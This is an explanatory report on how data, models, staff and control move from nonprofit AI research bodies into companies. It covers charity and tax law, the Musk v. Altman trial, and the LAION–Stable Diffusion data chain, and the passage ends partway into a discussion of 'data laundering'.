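# How nonprofit-to-commercial pipelines affect accountability in AI research organizations

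## What is a nonprofit-to-commercial pipeline, and what does accountability mean here?

A nonprofit-to-commercial pipeline is any regular route by which data, models, staff, money or control pass from a nonprofit research body to a company. AI research has many of them. Around 2015, universities still produced most new AI models, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025); companies now produce the vast majority. They build partly on datasets, models and benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) from universities and charities, and on people trained there. Some nonprofits have set up their own companies or handed their main work to one. Donors and taxpayers funded the nonprofit work because it had a public purpose, and it is often unclear who is accountable for serving that purpose once a company holds the results.

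### Why research bodies take nonprofit form

A nonprofit is an organisation that may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to those who control it, a rule lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. Directors, officers and trustees cannot take a share of the profits, although managers can draw salaries and some performance pay. A nonprofit therefore has no shareholders, and it generally puts its surplus back into its own work (Hwang and Lund, *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, 2025).

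In the United States, state law creates the nonprofit corporation, and federal tax law separately exempts it from income tax if it qualifies, usually under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. As Bull explains from a practitioner's perspective in *On OpenAI's Entity Structure and Governance*, the organisation must serve a charitable purpose and let no private person profit from it. In return, it generally pays no federal income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts. When most people say "charity", they mean an organisation with this status.

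The best-known explanation for why anyone would accept such a constraint comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 article "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise". Suppose a family is choosing a nursing home for a relative who cannot report reliably on the care. An owner who keeps the profits gains by cutting corners where the family will never see, while the manager of a nonprofit has less reason to do so because they cannot keep the savings. Families who understand this will prefer the nonprofit. Hansmann called the problem contract failure, meaning that an ordinary contract gives little protection when the buyer cannot check quality. Donors are even less able to check, since they pay for something that other people receive.

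Few of an AI lab's donors and users can check how it filtered a dataset or whether it ran a safety test properly. People did trust nonprofit labs enough to donate money and accept lower pay. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI received about $137 million in donations in its first four years. It also reports that when co-founder Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, nine accepted.

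Hansmann's argument has had critics almost from the start. Ira Mark Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) separates donors from customers and holds that contract failure helps to explain only the organisations that donors support. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes much further, arguing that managers of nonprofits and for-profits alike will cheat when nobody can tell, because even a manager who cannot take home the profits can save effort by doing poor work. It also argues that nonprofit status does not signal trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy provider can adopt it at least as easily as a trustworthy one. Hwang and Lund object that nonprofits also thrive where buyers can judge the product well, as with the Danish brewer Carlsberg, which a foundation controls. They think a sincere purpose serves some of the functions that shareholders serve elsewhere,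 by giving managers a direction, motivating staff and giving outsiders a standard to enforce. Brockman's nine recruits fit that account at least as well as they fit Hansmann's.

For AI labs, the narrow version of the trust argument seems the safest. The nondistribution constraint prevents one kind of abuse, insiders paying themselves the profits. It does little to prevent carelessness or mission drift, the gradual shift of an organisation's conduct away from its stated purpose, often towards what its funders reward. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that foundations concerned about drift now ask her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?"

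### Four routes into a company

The simplest route is open release, where a nonprofit publishes data or a model for anyone to take. Common Crawl, a US charity founded in 2007, gives away an archive of more than 300 billion web pages. According to Common Crawl's history, OpenAI reported in 2020 that filtered text from the archive supplied most of the training tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from) for GPT-3. The Mozilla Foundation studied the charity when it had only a handful of employees and concluded that generative AI in its current form would probably not exist without Common Crawl.

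A nonprofit can instead license its assets to a company it chooses. In 2018 ProPublica reported that Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had given the start-up Paige.AI exclusive use of its archive of 25 million patient tissue slides in exchange for about nine percent of the company.

People also move from nonprofits to companies, and they take knowledge that no licence covers. GeekWire found that by May 2026 at least ten former staff of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, had joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, including the core of the group behind Ai2's open OLMo models. People can move back, too. Ali Farhadi joined Ai2 in 2015 and co-founded its spinout Xnor.ai, which Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. Farhadi then worked at Apple, returned in 2023 to run Ai2, and left in March 2026, according to GeekWire. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley,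 2026) reported that Farhadi was leading the Microsoft team by August. Researchers may even work for a company and a university at once; GeekWire expected Farhadi and two of the other researchers to keep their professorships at the University of Washington.

Finally, a whole organisation can convert into a company or come to control one. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 moved its work into a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's board.

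Real cases often combine these. FutureHouse, a San Francisco charity that builds AI systems for scientific research, launched a for-profit spinout, Edison Scientific, in November 2025. In *Announcing Edison Scientific* (2025), FutureHouse's two founders, Rodriques and White, said that part of the team would move to the company, that the company would develop and sell the charity's "AI Scientist", and that they would run both organisations for the time being. FutureHouse says that the two organisations are independent, that they share an office, and that it has access to Edison's technology.

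The route determines how much leverage the nonprofit keeps. A licence is a contract, so a hospital can in principle write conditions into it and sue if the company breaks them. A charity that publishes an archive for everyone has no particular company to bargain with, though it can attach terms of use. When researchers resign, their old employer has very little to bargain with. In a conversion, the body that would have bargained with the company may itself change.

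### What it means to be accountable

The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they need not follow in a given case, but they must be possible. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, which often treats accountability as a synonym for good behaviour, and people can check against the facts whether it is met.

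Bovens's definition excludes several practices that organisations often offer in place of accountability. Publishing documents doesn't count if no particular forum examines them, and consulting people before a decision doesn't count because accountability looks back at what the actor did.

For a research body, the definition raises four questions about who answers, to whom, for what, and under what sanction. (Bovens lists the first three, then asks why the actor feels obliged to answer. The question about sanctions comes from the definition.) The table applies these questions to four kinds of organisation. One is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected by the company. The attorney general, who also appears in the table, is the US state official who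 supervises charities on the public's behalf. The table leaves out laws that bind everybody, such as those on copyright and fraud.

| | Who answers | To whom | For what | Under what sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | The organisation and its directors | The attorney general and the tax authority; donors, informally | Using its assets for its stated purpose, without favours to insiders | Lawsuits, tax penalties, loss of exemption, loss of donations |
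| University lab | The lab's head and the university | Ethics review boards, research funders and academic peers | Treatment of research subjects, terms of grants, soundness of results | Refusal of approval, loss of grants, loss of reputation |
| Ordinary company | Directors and executives | Shareholders | Running the business in the shareholders' interest | Removal by vote, lawsuits on the company's behalf |
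| PBC | Directors and executives | Shareholders | Balancing profit, the stated benefit and the interests of those affected | Much the same as for an ordinary company |

A university is often a charity itself, so the top row can apply to it as well.

Charities are less closely supervised than the table suggests. Hwang and Lund observe that attorneys general usually lack the resources and incentives to monitor nonprofits closely, and that donors may not be attentive enough to stop self-dealing. A company's shareholders have their own money at stake and can elect directors, inspect the books and sue. A charity's duty is therefore broader and more demanding than a company's, but its enforcers have less reason to act. A PBC has some of a charity's breadth of purpose, but its enforcers are still its shareholders, and the people its stated benefit is supposed to help do not get a vote.

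### How duties stay behind

The duties in that table apply to organisations. When data, code and skills leave an organisation, the duties usually do not go with them.

Ai2 is a mild example, since nobody there did anything improper. The institute publishes its models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), training data, code and evaluation tools so that outsiders can inspect and reproduce the models. Its former researchers took what they had learned from building models this way to Microsoft. Ai2's charitable purpose stayed with Ai2 and doesn't oblige Microsoft to publish anything.

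With data, the mismatch can be greater, because a complaint may go to the party least able to fix the problem. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 US news publishers raised "significant legal concerns" about Common Crawl's collection of their pages and told it to stop and to delete its archive. Even if the charity did both, companies would still have the copies they had already downloaded and the models they had already trained on them. The publishers can also pursue those companies, but they have to establish what each one took and what it did with it.

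Bovens calls a version of this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell whom to blame. With a single public agency, outsiders can hold the whole agency responsible and let it sort out the blame internally. This approach fails for a pipeline because no single organisation contains the whole chain. If a charity collects the data, a university lab cleans it and a company trains the model, each can blame the others.

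Some organizations may deliberately use a nonprofit-to-commercial pipeline for regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its substance stays the same. A company would be doing this if it had a nonprofit partner gather material under a rule written for researchers, then trained a commercial product on that material. The same sequence can also happen innocently, when a researcher publishes a dataset and a company finds it years later, so the sequence alone proves little about anyone's motives.

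A charity can carry its duties over to the company it creates by putting conditions in a licence or by keeping shares and voting rights. But someone then has to be willing to enforce the conditions or use the votes, possibly against a company that now funds the charity.

### The case for the pipeline

There is a good argument for accepting all this, and it starts with computing costs. According to early 2025 figures from The Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI spent $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and upward of $100 million on a later model. EleutherAI's entire annual budget at the time was under $3 million. When Farhadi left Ai2, its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether keeping pace with the technology giants was the best use of philanthropic money. Rodriques and White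 make a similar point about FutureHouse. Executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had asked about its tools, and the founders did not think donations should pay for billing systems and customer support when investors would supply more money, faster. Edison Scientific has since raised $70 million from investors.

Donations also create pressure. Ai2's main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation, now funds individual proposals instead of giving it an overall annual budget, and people with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that this contributed to the departures. The foundation says Ai2's work and mission are unchanged. Bull, writing after OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023, adds that companies often handle such crises better than charities because shared financial interests push the parties to settle, and a board that dismisses a successful chief executive without clear reasons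 can expect a lawsuit.

The other half of the argument is that people who publish research openly want others to use it, including companies. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, denies a charge made in The Atlantic in November 2025 that the foundation had lied to publishers, and says it exists to make an archive of the web freely available to researchers, educators, journalists and developers. On this view, a company that trains a model on the archive is using it as intended. A rule that kept companies out might also harm small ones most, since the largest can afford to crawl the web for themselves.

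I find nothing in the record to suggest that nonprofits could match the giants' spending on donations alone.

 money can solve that problem without settling the other one, though. A company can pay for the computers and still owe an explanation to somebody. Rodriques and White promise "strict controls" against self-dealing while they run both FutureHouse and Edison, but they name no one outside the two organisations who will check those controls. By default that job falls to the attorney general.

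## What does charity law require when a nonprofit's assets move into a company, and who can enforce it?

A US charity may sell an asset to a company, license it, or put it into a business it shares with investors. Charity law limits the purpose of such a deal, its price and what insiders can gain from it. State attorneys general enforce the state laws that govern a charity's property and directors. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces the separate federal conditions for tax exemption.

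### What the charity and its directors owe

A charity must use its assets for the purpose written in its founding document. Joanna Smykowski, an attorney, told Nonprofit Quarterly that intellectual property, brand value and access to data can all qualify as charitable assets.

How strictly the rule limits a nonprofit depends on how its purpose is worded. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law specialist at UCLA, discussed OpenAI's wording with Rob Wiblin in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (2024). OpenAI's Delaware certificate committed it to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and to seeking to open-source that technology "when applicable". Its California registration described research for humanity's benefit, free of any need to make money, which Chan Loui considered more aspirational. A board that wants to bring in investors can justify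 many different arrangements under wording this broad.

Donors can narrow the purpose by attaching terms to a gift. If the charity sells an asset, the purpose restriction carries over to the proceeds. A buyer who pays a fair price usually takes the asset free of the restriction, unless the charity wrote conditions into the contract. So a charity can lawfully sell a dataset to a company that then restricts access to it, if the sale served the charity's purpose and the proceeds continue to serve it.

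Directors owe the charity duties of care and loyalty. Before a large sale, they must inform themselves, usually by getting an independent valuation, and exclude anyone with a stake in the buyer from the decision. Many lawyers add a duty of obedience to the charity's stated purpose, a duty with no close equivalent in an ordinary company.

Fair value is harder to establish when the asset is control. In 2024, OpenAI was considering a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business in exchange for shares, with a figure of about $37.5 billion under discussion. Wiblin argued that the board should ask what others would pay for control, and separately what control was worth to the mission. Chan Loui agreed that money might never make up for losing the power to direct the company, but also said that the nonprofit could not pursue its purpose without investment, and that investors might not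 invest while it stayed in charge. An appraiser can estimate the market price of a controlling stake, but the board has to judge what that stake is worth to a mission of safe AI.

Federal tax law adds two prohibitions that are often confused. The ban on private inurement forbids a charity's earnings from going to insiders such as founders and directors, with no exception for small amounts. The ban on private benefit also covers outsiders, but it allows benefits incidental to the charitable work. For example, a company that gains from a charity's published research receives an incidental benefit. The benefit would be much harder to defend if the charity had chosen its research agenda to suit that company.

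A nonprofit can violate the limits on private benefit even when the price is fair. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) cites a case in which several for-profit companies controlled a nonprofit, est of Hawaii, through contracts. The companies had no formal control over its structure, and the amounts it paid them were reasonable. The Tax Court still denied the nonprofit tax exemption because the companies could use it for their own ends.

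### When a charity shares a business with investors

The same ruling is the IRS's main guidance on whether a charity can put everything it owns into a joint venture with a for-profit company. It compares two imaginary hospital owners that need money, each of which moves its whole hospital into a limited liability company (LLC) owned jointly with an investor. The IRS ruled that one owner would keep its tax exemption and the other would lose it.

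| | Venture the IRS approved | Venture the IRS rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The charity picks three members and the investor two | Each side picks three |
| Written purpose | Serving the community overrides profit | Running health facilities, with no binding charitable duty |
| Day-to-day manager | An unrelated company | A subsidiary of the investor |
| Renewing the manager's contract | Both parties must agree | The manager decides |
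| Chief executive and finance chief | The board selects them | The charity agrees in advance to two people who used to work for the investor |
| Contracts that need board approval | All above a set sum | Only "unusually large" ones |

The two ventures had similar financial terms but differed in who had control. In both, each owner received a share equal in value to what it put in, and the venture paid its manager a normal fee. In the rejected venture, the charity could not start a new community service without the agreement of at least one of the investor's board members, and the charity's appointees would get most of their information from executives with ties to the investor. The IRS also noted that nobody who made the decision at the approved charity had a stake in the investor or a promise of a job there.

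The IRS applied this reasoning in *Determination Letter 201744019* (2017) when it revoked the exemption of a nonprofit that had leased its hospital to a for-profit operator. The lease required the operator to keep an acute-care hospital and a charity-care policy, but the IRS concluded that the nonprofit could not enforce a community-benefit standard or keep ultimate authority over the hospital.

An AI charity that moves its models and staff into a joint venture would face the same questions about who picks the board and whether the mission legally outranks profit. But the ruling concerns only LLCs taxed as partnerships, whose activities count as the charity's own. A corporation, including a PBC, is a separate taxpayer, and its activities do not automatically count as those of a charity that owns shares in it. Chan Loui pointed out that a charity could own a spaghetti factory, so long as the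 factory paid its taxes and the profits went to the charitable purpose.

### A worked example: the $40 million dataset

Congress enacted section 4958 of the tax code in 1996 to give the IRS a milder sanction than revoking a charity's tax exemption. The section taxes insiders who receive more from a charity than they give in return. The details below come from the IRS's manual for examiners, *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*.

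Suppose a charity grants a company an exclusive licence to a dataset for $5 million, when the licence would fetch $40 million on the open market. One of the charity's voting directors owns 40 percent of the company's voting shares.

The tax applies only to deals with a "disqualified person", meaning someone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity during the previous five years. The term covers every voting director and any corporation in which disqualified persons together hold more than 35 percent of the votes, as they do in this company.

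The excess benefit is the value the charity gave minus the value it received:

$40 million − $5 million = $35 million

The company owes an initial tax of 25 percent, or $8.75 million. It must also correct the deal by paying the charity the missing $35 million in cash, plus interest. If it has not done so by the time the IRS assesses the initial tax or mails a formal notice of deficiency, it owes a further 200 percent, or $70 million, bringing the total tax to $78.75 million. If the company repaid only $20 million, the 200 percent tax would apply to the unpaid $15 million and come to $30 million, ignoring interest.

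The taxes go to the government, and only the correction goes to the charity. If the charity agrees, the company can return the property instead of paying cash and get credit for the property's value on the day of the deal or the day of return, whichever is lower. This works well enough for a building, but a company that returns a dataset after training a model on it still has the model, so the charity would have good reason to insist on cash.

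The directors who approved the licence face a much smaller tax. A manager who knowingly and wilfully takes part in such a deal owes 10 percent of the excess benefit, which here would be $3.5 million, but the law caps the tax at $20,000 per transaction for all managers combined. A manager who relied on a professional's reasoned written opinion will usually owe nothing.

Now suppose the director owns 10 percent of the company. That shareholding no longer makes the company a disqualified person, unless relatives and other insiders of the charity hold enough to push the total above 35 percent. The IRS could still argue that the charity benefited the director indirectly through the company, but that is a harder case to make because a rise in the value of a minority shareholding is not a payment to the shareholder. If the IRS valued the director's gain at a tenth of the $35 million, the excess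 benefit would be $3.5 million, the initial tax $875,000 and the second tax $7 million.

The charity has lost just as much as before. The directors may have breached their duties under state law, and the licence may give the company an unlawful private benefit. But the IRS remedies private benefit by revoking the charity's tax exemption, which punishes the charity and leaves the company with its cheap licence.

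**Free release.** Suppose the charity publishes the dataset for anyone to use. Section 4958 disregards a benefit that someone receives only as a member of the group the charity exists to serve. If the charity's purpose is to give researchers and developers open data, the director's company can download the dataset on the same terms as everyone else. The tax then does not apply, even though the company pays nothing instead of the earlier $5 million. The private benefit objection very likely fails too. This result makes sense because the company's competitors also get the dataset, but it means that the route that hands over the most data faces the fewest legal checks.

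| Rule | 40% stake | 10% stake | Free release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose restriction | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Directors' duties | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| Fair value | Applies | Applies | No sale to price |
| Ban on private inurement | Applies | Applies if the director gains personally | Falls away |
| Ban on private benefit | Applies | Applies | Falls away unless the release favours one company |
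| Section 4958 taxes | $8.75 million, then $70 million | Probably none on the company | None |

A careful board can make the $5 million price hard to challenge, even in the 40 percent case. If members with no conflict of interest approve the price in advance, rely on appropriate data about comparable deals and promptly record their reasons, the law presumes that the price is fair. The IRS must then produce evidence strong enough to rebut those data. Comparable deals may be scarce for an unusual dataset, in which case the price would depend heavily on the appraiser's judgment.

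Section 4958 does not tax fixed payments under a binding first contract with someone who was not yet a disqualified person. A company could therefore avoid the tax by signing its licence before its founder joined the charity's board. A director who resigned the day before signing would still count as a disqualified person, because the section looks back five years. The section also excludes private foundations, which face a separate ban on self-dealing, and many government bodies, which can include public universities.

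### Why know-how leaves without a price

When researchers left Ai2 for Microsoft, nobody had to put a value on the experience they took with them. Section 4958 covers benefits that the charity provides, and a charity provides nothing when an employee resigns. Employees keep their general skills, while the employer owns things such as code, patents, confidential files and trade secrets. Trade-secret law protects information only while it stays secret, so a nonprofit that publishes its methods gives up most of that protection.

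Even a company that guards its trade secrets can struggle to protect them in court after an employee leaves. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, accused OpenAI of trade-secret theft after an engineer, Xuechen Li, left. According to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the judge found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had already amended its complaint once and could not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. The judge did not let xAI amend again. A charity with a small legal budget and a public code repository would have a weaker case than xAI did.

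The law treats a transfer differently when the charity itself arranges it. If a board moves its whole research team into a company it has created, the directors have made a decision that someone can challenge, and the team's code and patents have probably moved too. Chan Loui said that OpenAI's employees "got moved down to the for-profit" in this way, and that this left few people to stand up for the nonprofit because the staff now had an interest in the company.

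### Who can enforce the rules

The attorney general is the main enforcer under state law and can investigate a charity, negotiate conditions on a deal, or sue to recover assets. Attorneys general used these powers when nonprofit health plans became companies, and California's did so in the 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Chan Loui valued their involvement in the OpenAI negotiations because it meant someone outside the nonprofit was speaking for it.

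Members of the public can ask an attorney general to act but generally cannot compel one to. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of dozens of California foundations and nonprofits, met the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2025 and sent an urgent letter in June. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that the coalition wanted Bonta to have OpenAI's charitable assets valued and to move those unrelated to the business into an independent nonprofit. The coalition thought up to $300 billion was at stake. It had no vote in the nonprofit and no ownership in the company, so it had to rely on publicity for leverage.

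The IRS can impose the section 4958 taxes, revoke the exemption, or both, as the IRS's *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions* explains. The IRS manual tells examiners to weigh the size of the excess benefit against the charity's charitable work, whether the charity has provided excess benefits before, what safeguards it had and whether it has fixed the problem. If the charity starts fixing the problem only after the IRS finds it, that is never enough by itself to keep the exemption. Revocation can also come very late. In the leased-hospital case, the IRS released its letter in November 2017 and made the loss of exemption effective from February 2011.

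Directors can usually sue on the charity's behalf and have the best information, but they are also the people most likely to have approved the deal. In May 2026, Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and company were identical except for one person. A director there who wanted the nonprofit to sue the company would have needed the support of colleagues who ran both.

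A donor who makes an unconditional gift normally loses any right to sue over its use, partly because the attorney general is supposed to represent everyone who benefits from the charity. A donor who attached conditions has a better claim but must prove what they were, often years later and from informal messages, as one very rich donor tried to do.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in February 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024 and then in federal court that August. His central claim was that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, breached a charitable trust by moving the nonprofit's intellectual property and employees into a for-profit company. He also claimed that they unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft aided the breach by investing $13 billion.

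Musk first asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's planned conversion while the case went on, and she refused in March 2025. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but thought it a toss-up whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. She offered an early trial because of the public interest in the question. In April 2025, California's attorney general declined to join the lawsuit.

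In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide four counts, including breach of charitable trust, without a trial. She refused in January 2026. OpenAI had argued, among other things, that Musk had no standing, or legal right to bring the claim, because he had donated through an intermediary. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), the judge answered that such a rule would leave many charitable trusts without an enforcer, "contrary to the modern trend". She found the evidence unclear but sufficient for trial on Musk's claim that he gave on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. She rejected a separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense.

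That ruling may matter more to other donors than anything that happened afterwards, because the judge accepted that a donor could sue over the terms of a gift even when the money had passed through an intermediary. However, it is one trial judge's decision and does not bind other courts.

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and covered three of Musk's dozens of claims: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and Microsoft's alleged help. The jury heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses. Much of the evidence concerned what the founders had promised one another. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes a 2015 exchange in which Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years and Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." Weeks later, Altman wrote of plans for a "pure play" nonprofit. Musk's lawyers also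 questioned Brockman about his private journal. In a 2017 note, which the judge had quoted in January, Brockman wrote, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit".

OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust and that the nonprofit had spent them years earlier. They said Musk had wanted to control any for-profit company himself and had sued only after founding a competitor. They also pointed out that the nonprofit now held a stake worth roughly $200 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared that last argument in his closing to a bank robber's defence that there was still plenty of money in the bank.

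It is a good reply on price. If the directors transferred assets for less than they were worth, the size of what remains doesn't excuse them. But the $200 billion does bear on whether the charity got fair value, and nobody can judge that without deciding what the charity gave up.

The jury never reached the merits of Musk's case against OpenAI. Musk had three years to sue, so he had to show a breach that happened, or that he could first reasonably have discovered, in about 2021 or later. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk said the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. The judge had twice declined to decide the timing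 question herself because it was a dispute of fact.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment were filed too late. The claim against Microsoft failed with them. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion, but she accepted its verdict as the court's own, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims from the bench and said a brief written ruling would follow.

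The verdict also cut short the hearing on remedies. An expert for Musk had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations. Musk wanted the damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman removed from the board, and the for-profit structure undone.

Musk announced the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters it was "a substantive one" because it meant that Musk had held back the claims to use them against a competitor, Daily Journal reported. Claims and counterclaims outside the trial were still pending, so Molo planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal before they were resolved. An appeal would also be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The judge said "a substantial amount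 of evidence" supported the jury (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reproduces the verdict form, which shows answers only to the questions about time limits. The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether anyone breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly. It did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk's own conduct, including his attempts to hire away its staff, should bar him from relief. It also did not consider whether OpenAI had kept its safety mission. The judge restricted evidence on AI safety throughout and told the parties that the case was about a charitable trust.

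The time limit is a serious problem for anyone challenging a gradual conversion. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, took its largest Microsoft investment to that point in 2023 and completed its recapitalization in 2025. A donor who sues at the beginning may have little harm to show, because the nonprofit still controls everything, but waiting until the harm is plain risks a ruling that the time limit began running years earlier. Time limits therefore favour organisations that change in small steps, although there are good reasons to have them, since memories fade and investors need to know what they have bought. The verdict does not bind attorneys general, who were not parties to the case and have their own time limits under state law.

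### How England and Germany divide the job

England and Wales rely less on lawsuits than the US does and more on a specialist regulator, the Charity Commission. It keeps a public register of charities and can open a formal inquiry without waiting for a donor to sue. The Charities Act 2011 lets it demand documents, suspend or remove trustees (the equivalent of a US charity's directors), and appoint an interim manager. A private person with an interest in a charity can go to court but usually needs the Commission's permission first. A donor in Musk's position would therefore have started with a complaint to the Commission, which could have examined the transfer while it was happening. However, the Commission oversees a very large number of charities and has to choose which ones to examine.

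Germany has no national charity regulator. Many of its nonprofits are registered associations, and the local tax office decides whether an association's purposes qualify it for tax privileges. Under the German Fiscal Code, a tax-privileged association must spend its money on those purposes and may not pay profits to its members or disproportionate sums to anyone else. Its statutes must also commit its remaining assets to tax-privileged purposes if it dissolves or abandons its current purposes. An association that breaks these rules can lose its privileges and owe back taxes. State authorities supervise German foundations more directly, but an association answers mainly to its members and the tax office. The tax office reviews accounts and activities, which may contain little evidence that a company has downloaded a free dataset.

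## Who answers for datasets and models that nonprofits release and companies use?

LAION is a German registered association, so it answers mainly to its members and a tax office. In 2022 it published a free list of 5.85 billion captioned web images for training AI models. A university group in Munich trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on parts of the list. Stability AI, a London company, paid for the computing and then sold access to the model. LAION had built its list from Common Crawl's archive, so two nonprofits and a university separated the people in the pictures from the company that sold the product.

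### From a web page to a product

Common Crawl picks pages largely by formula. It says its crawler favours sites with high "harmonic centrality", a score that is higher for sites that much of the web can reach in a few clicks. It does little selection beyond that. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) found that Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in the data, on the principle that less curation makes the data useful for more kinds of research.

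LAION did much more filtering, nearly all of it automatic. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION searched the archive for images with "alt text", the short description a screen reader reads aloud to blind users. LAION downloaded the images on about 300 small rented servers and threw out very short captions and very small files. It then ran each pair through CLIP, a model OpenAI had released, which converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers. If the lists point in similar directions, the caption probably describes the image. LAION measured this by the cosine of the angle between them, and dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This removed around 90 percent of some 50 billion images.

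So an OpenAI model, CLIP, largely determined what went into LAION's list. Outsiders could not check what had shaped the selection because OpenAI never published the 400 million image-text pairs it had trained CLIP on. LAION's sponsors included Stability AI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models.

The Munich group, at Ludwig Maximilian University, worked on Stable Diffusion with researchers at the start-up Runway. Schuhmann and colleagues report that the model's training data included LAION's English pairs, a high-resolution subset, and a subset of 120 million images that a simple model rated as attractive. The developers released the trained model in August 2022 under a licence that allows commercial use but forbids certain harmful uses. Stability AI sold access through a service called DreamStudio and raised $101 million from investors that October.

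| Step | Who chose the content | Who paid | Who profited | Who could remove something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's archive | Common Crawl, mostly by formula | The founder's family foundation, with free storage from Amazon and gifts from AI companies | Companies that build on the free archive | Common Crawl, from future crawls |
| LAION-5B | LAION, using OpenAI's CLIP | Sponsors, including Stability AI | Developers of image generators | LAION can delete a link; the website can delete the image |
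| Stable Diffusion | The developers, who picked subsets of LAION's list | Stability AI, for the computing | Stability AI and anyone else who built on the model | Nobody, from copies already downloaded |
| DreamStudio | Stability AI, which chose the model and its filters | Investors and customers | Stability AI | Stability AI can block outputs or retrain |

Stability AI put money into two of the three steps that led to its product. It was the only party in the chain with a product to sell, and it was also the furthest from the websites the images came from.

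Somebody who wants a picture removed has to work out which of these parties to ask. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, recount what happened when a person found their own medical records through LAION-5B. A LAION author answered that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the dataset's curators "are not hosting any of these images". That was true, since LAION publishes links and not pictures. Removing the file from the website would also have stopped future users of the list from downloading it. But it would have done nothing about the copies that earlier users had made, and LAION had no record of who they all were. (LAION did briefly copy images while filtering them, and a photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued it over one such copy.)

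### Baio's "data laundering" argument

Andy Baio, a writer and technologist, named this arrangement in a September 2022 blog post, "AI Data Laundering". Baio observed that companies were routinely building commercial AI on datasets and models that universities and nonprofits had made for non-commercial purposes. The academic setting gives the collectors a better legal defence and more public sympathy. When they publish the results, a company can use them and tell anyone who objects that somebody else collected the data. In some cases the company has also paid for the collection.

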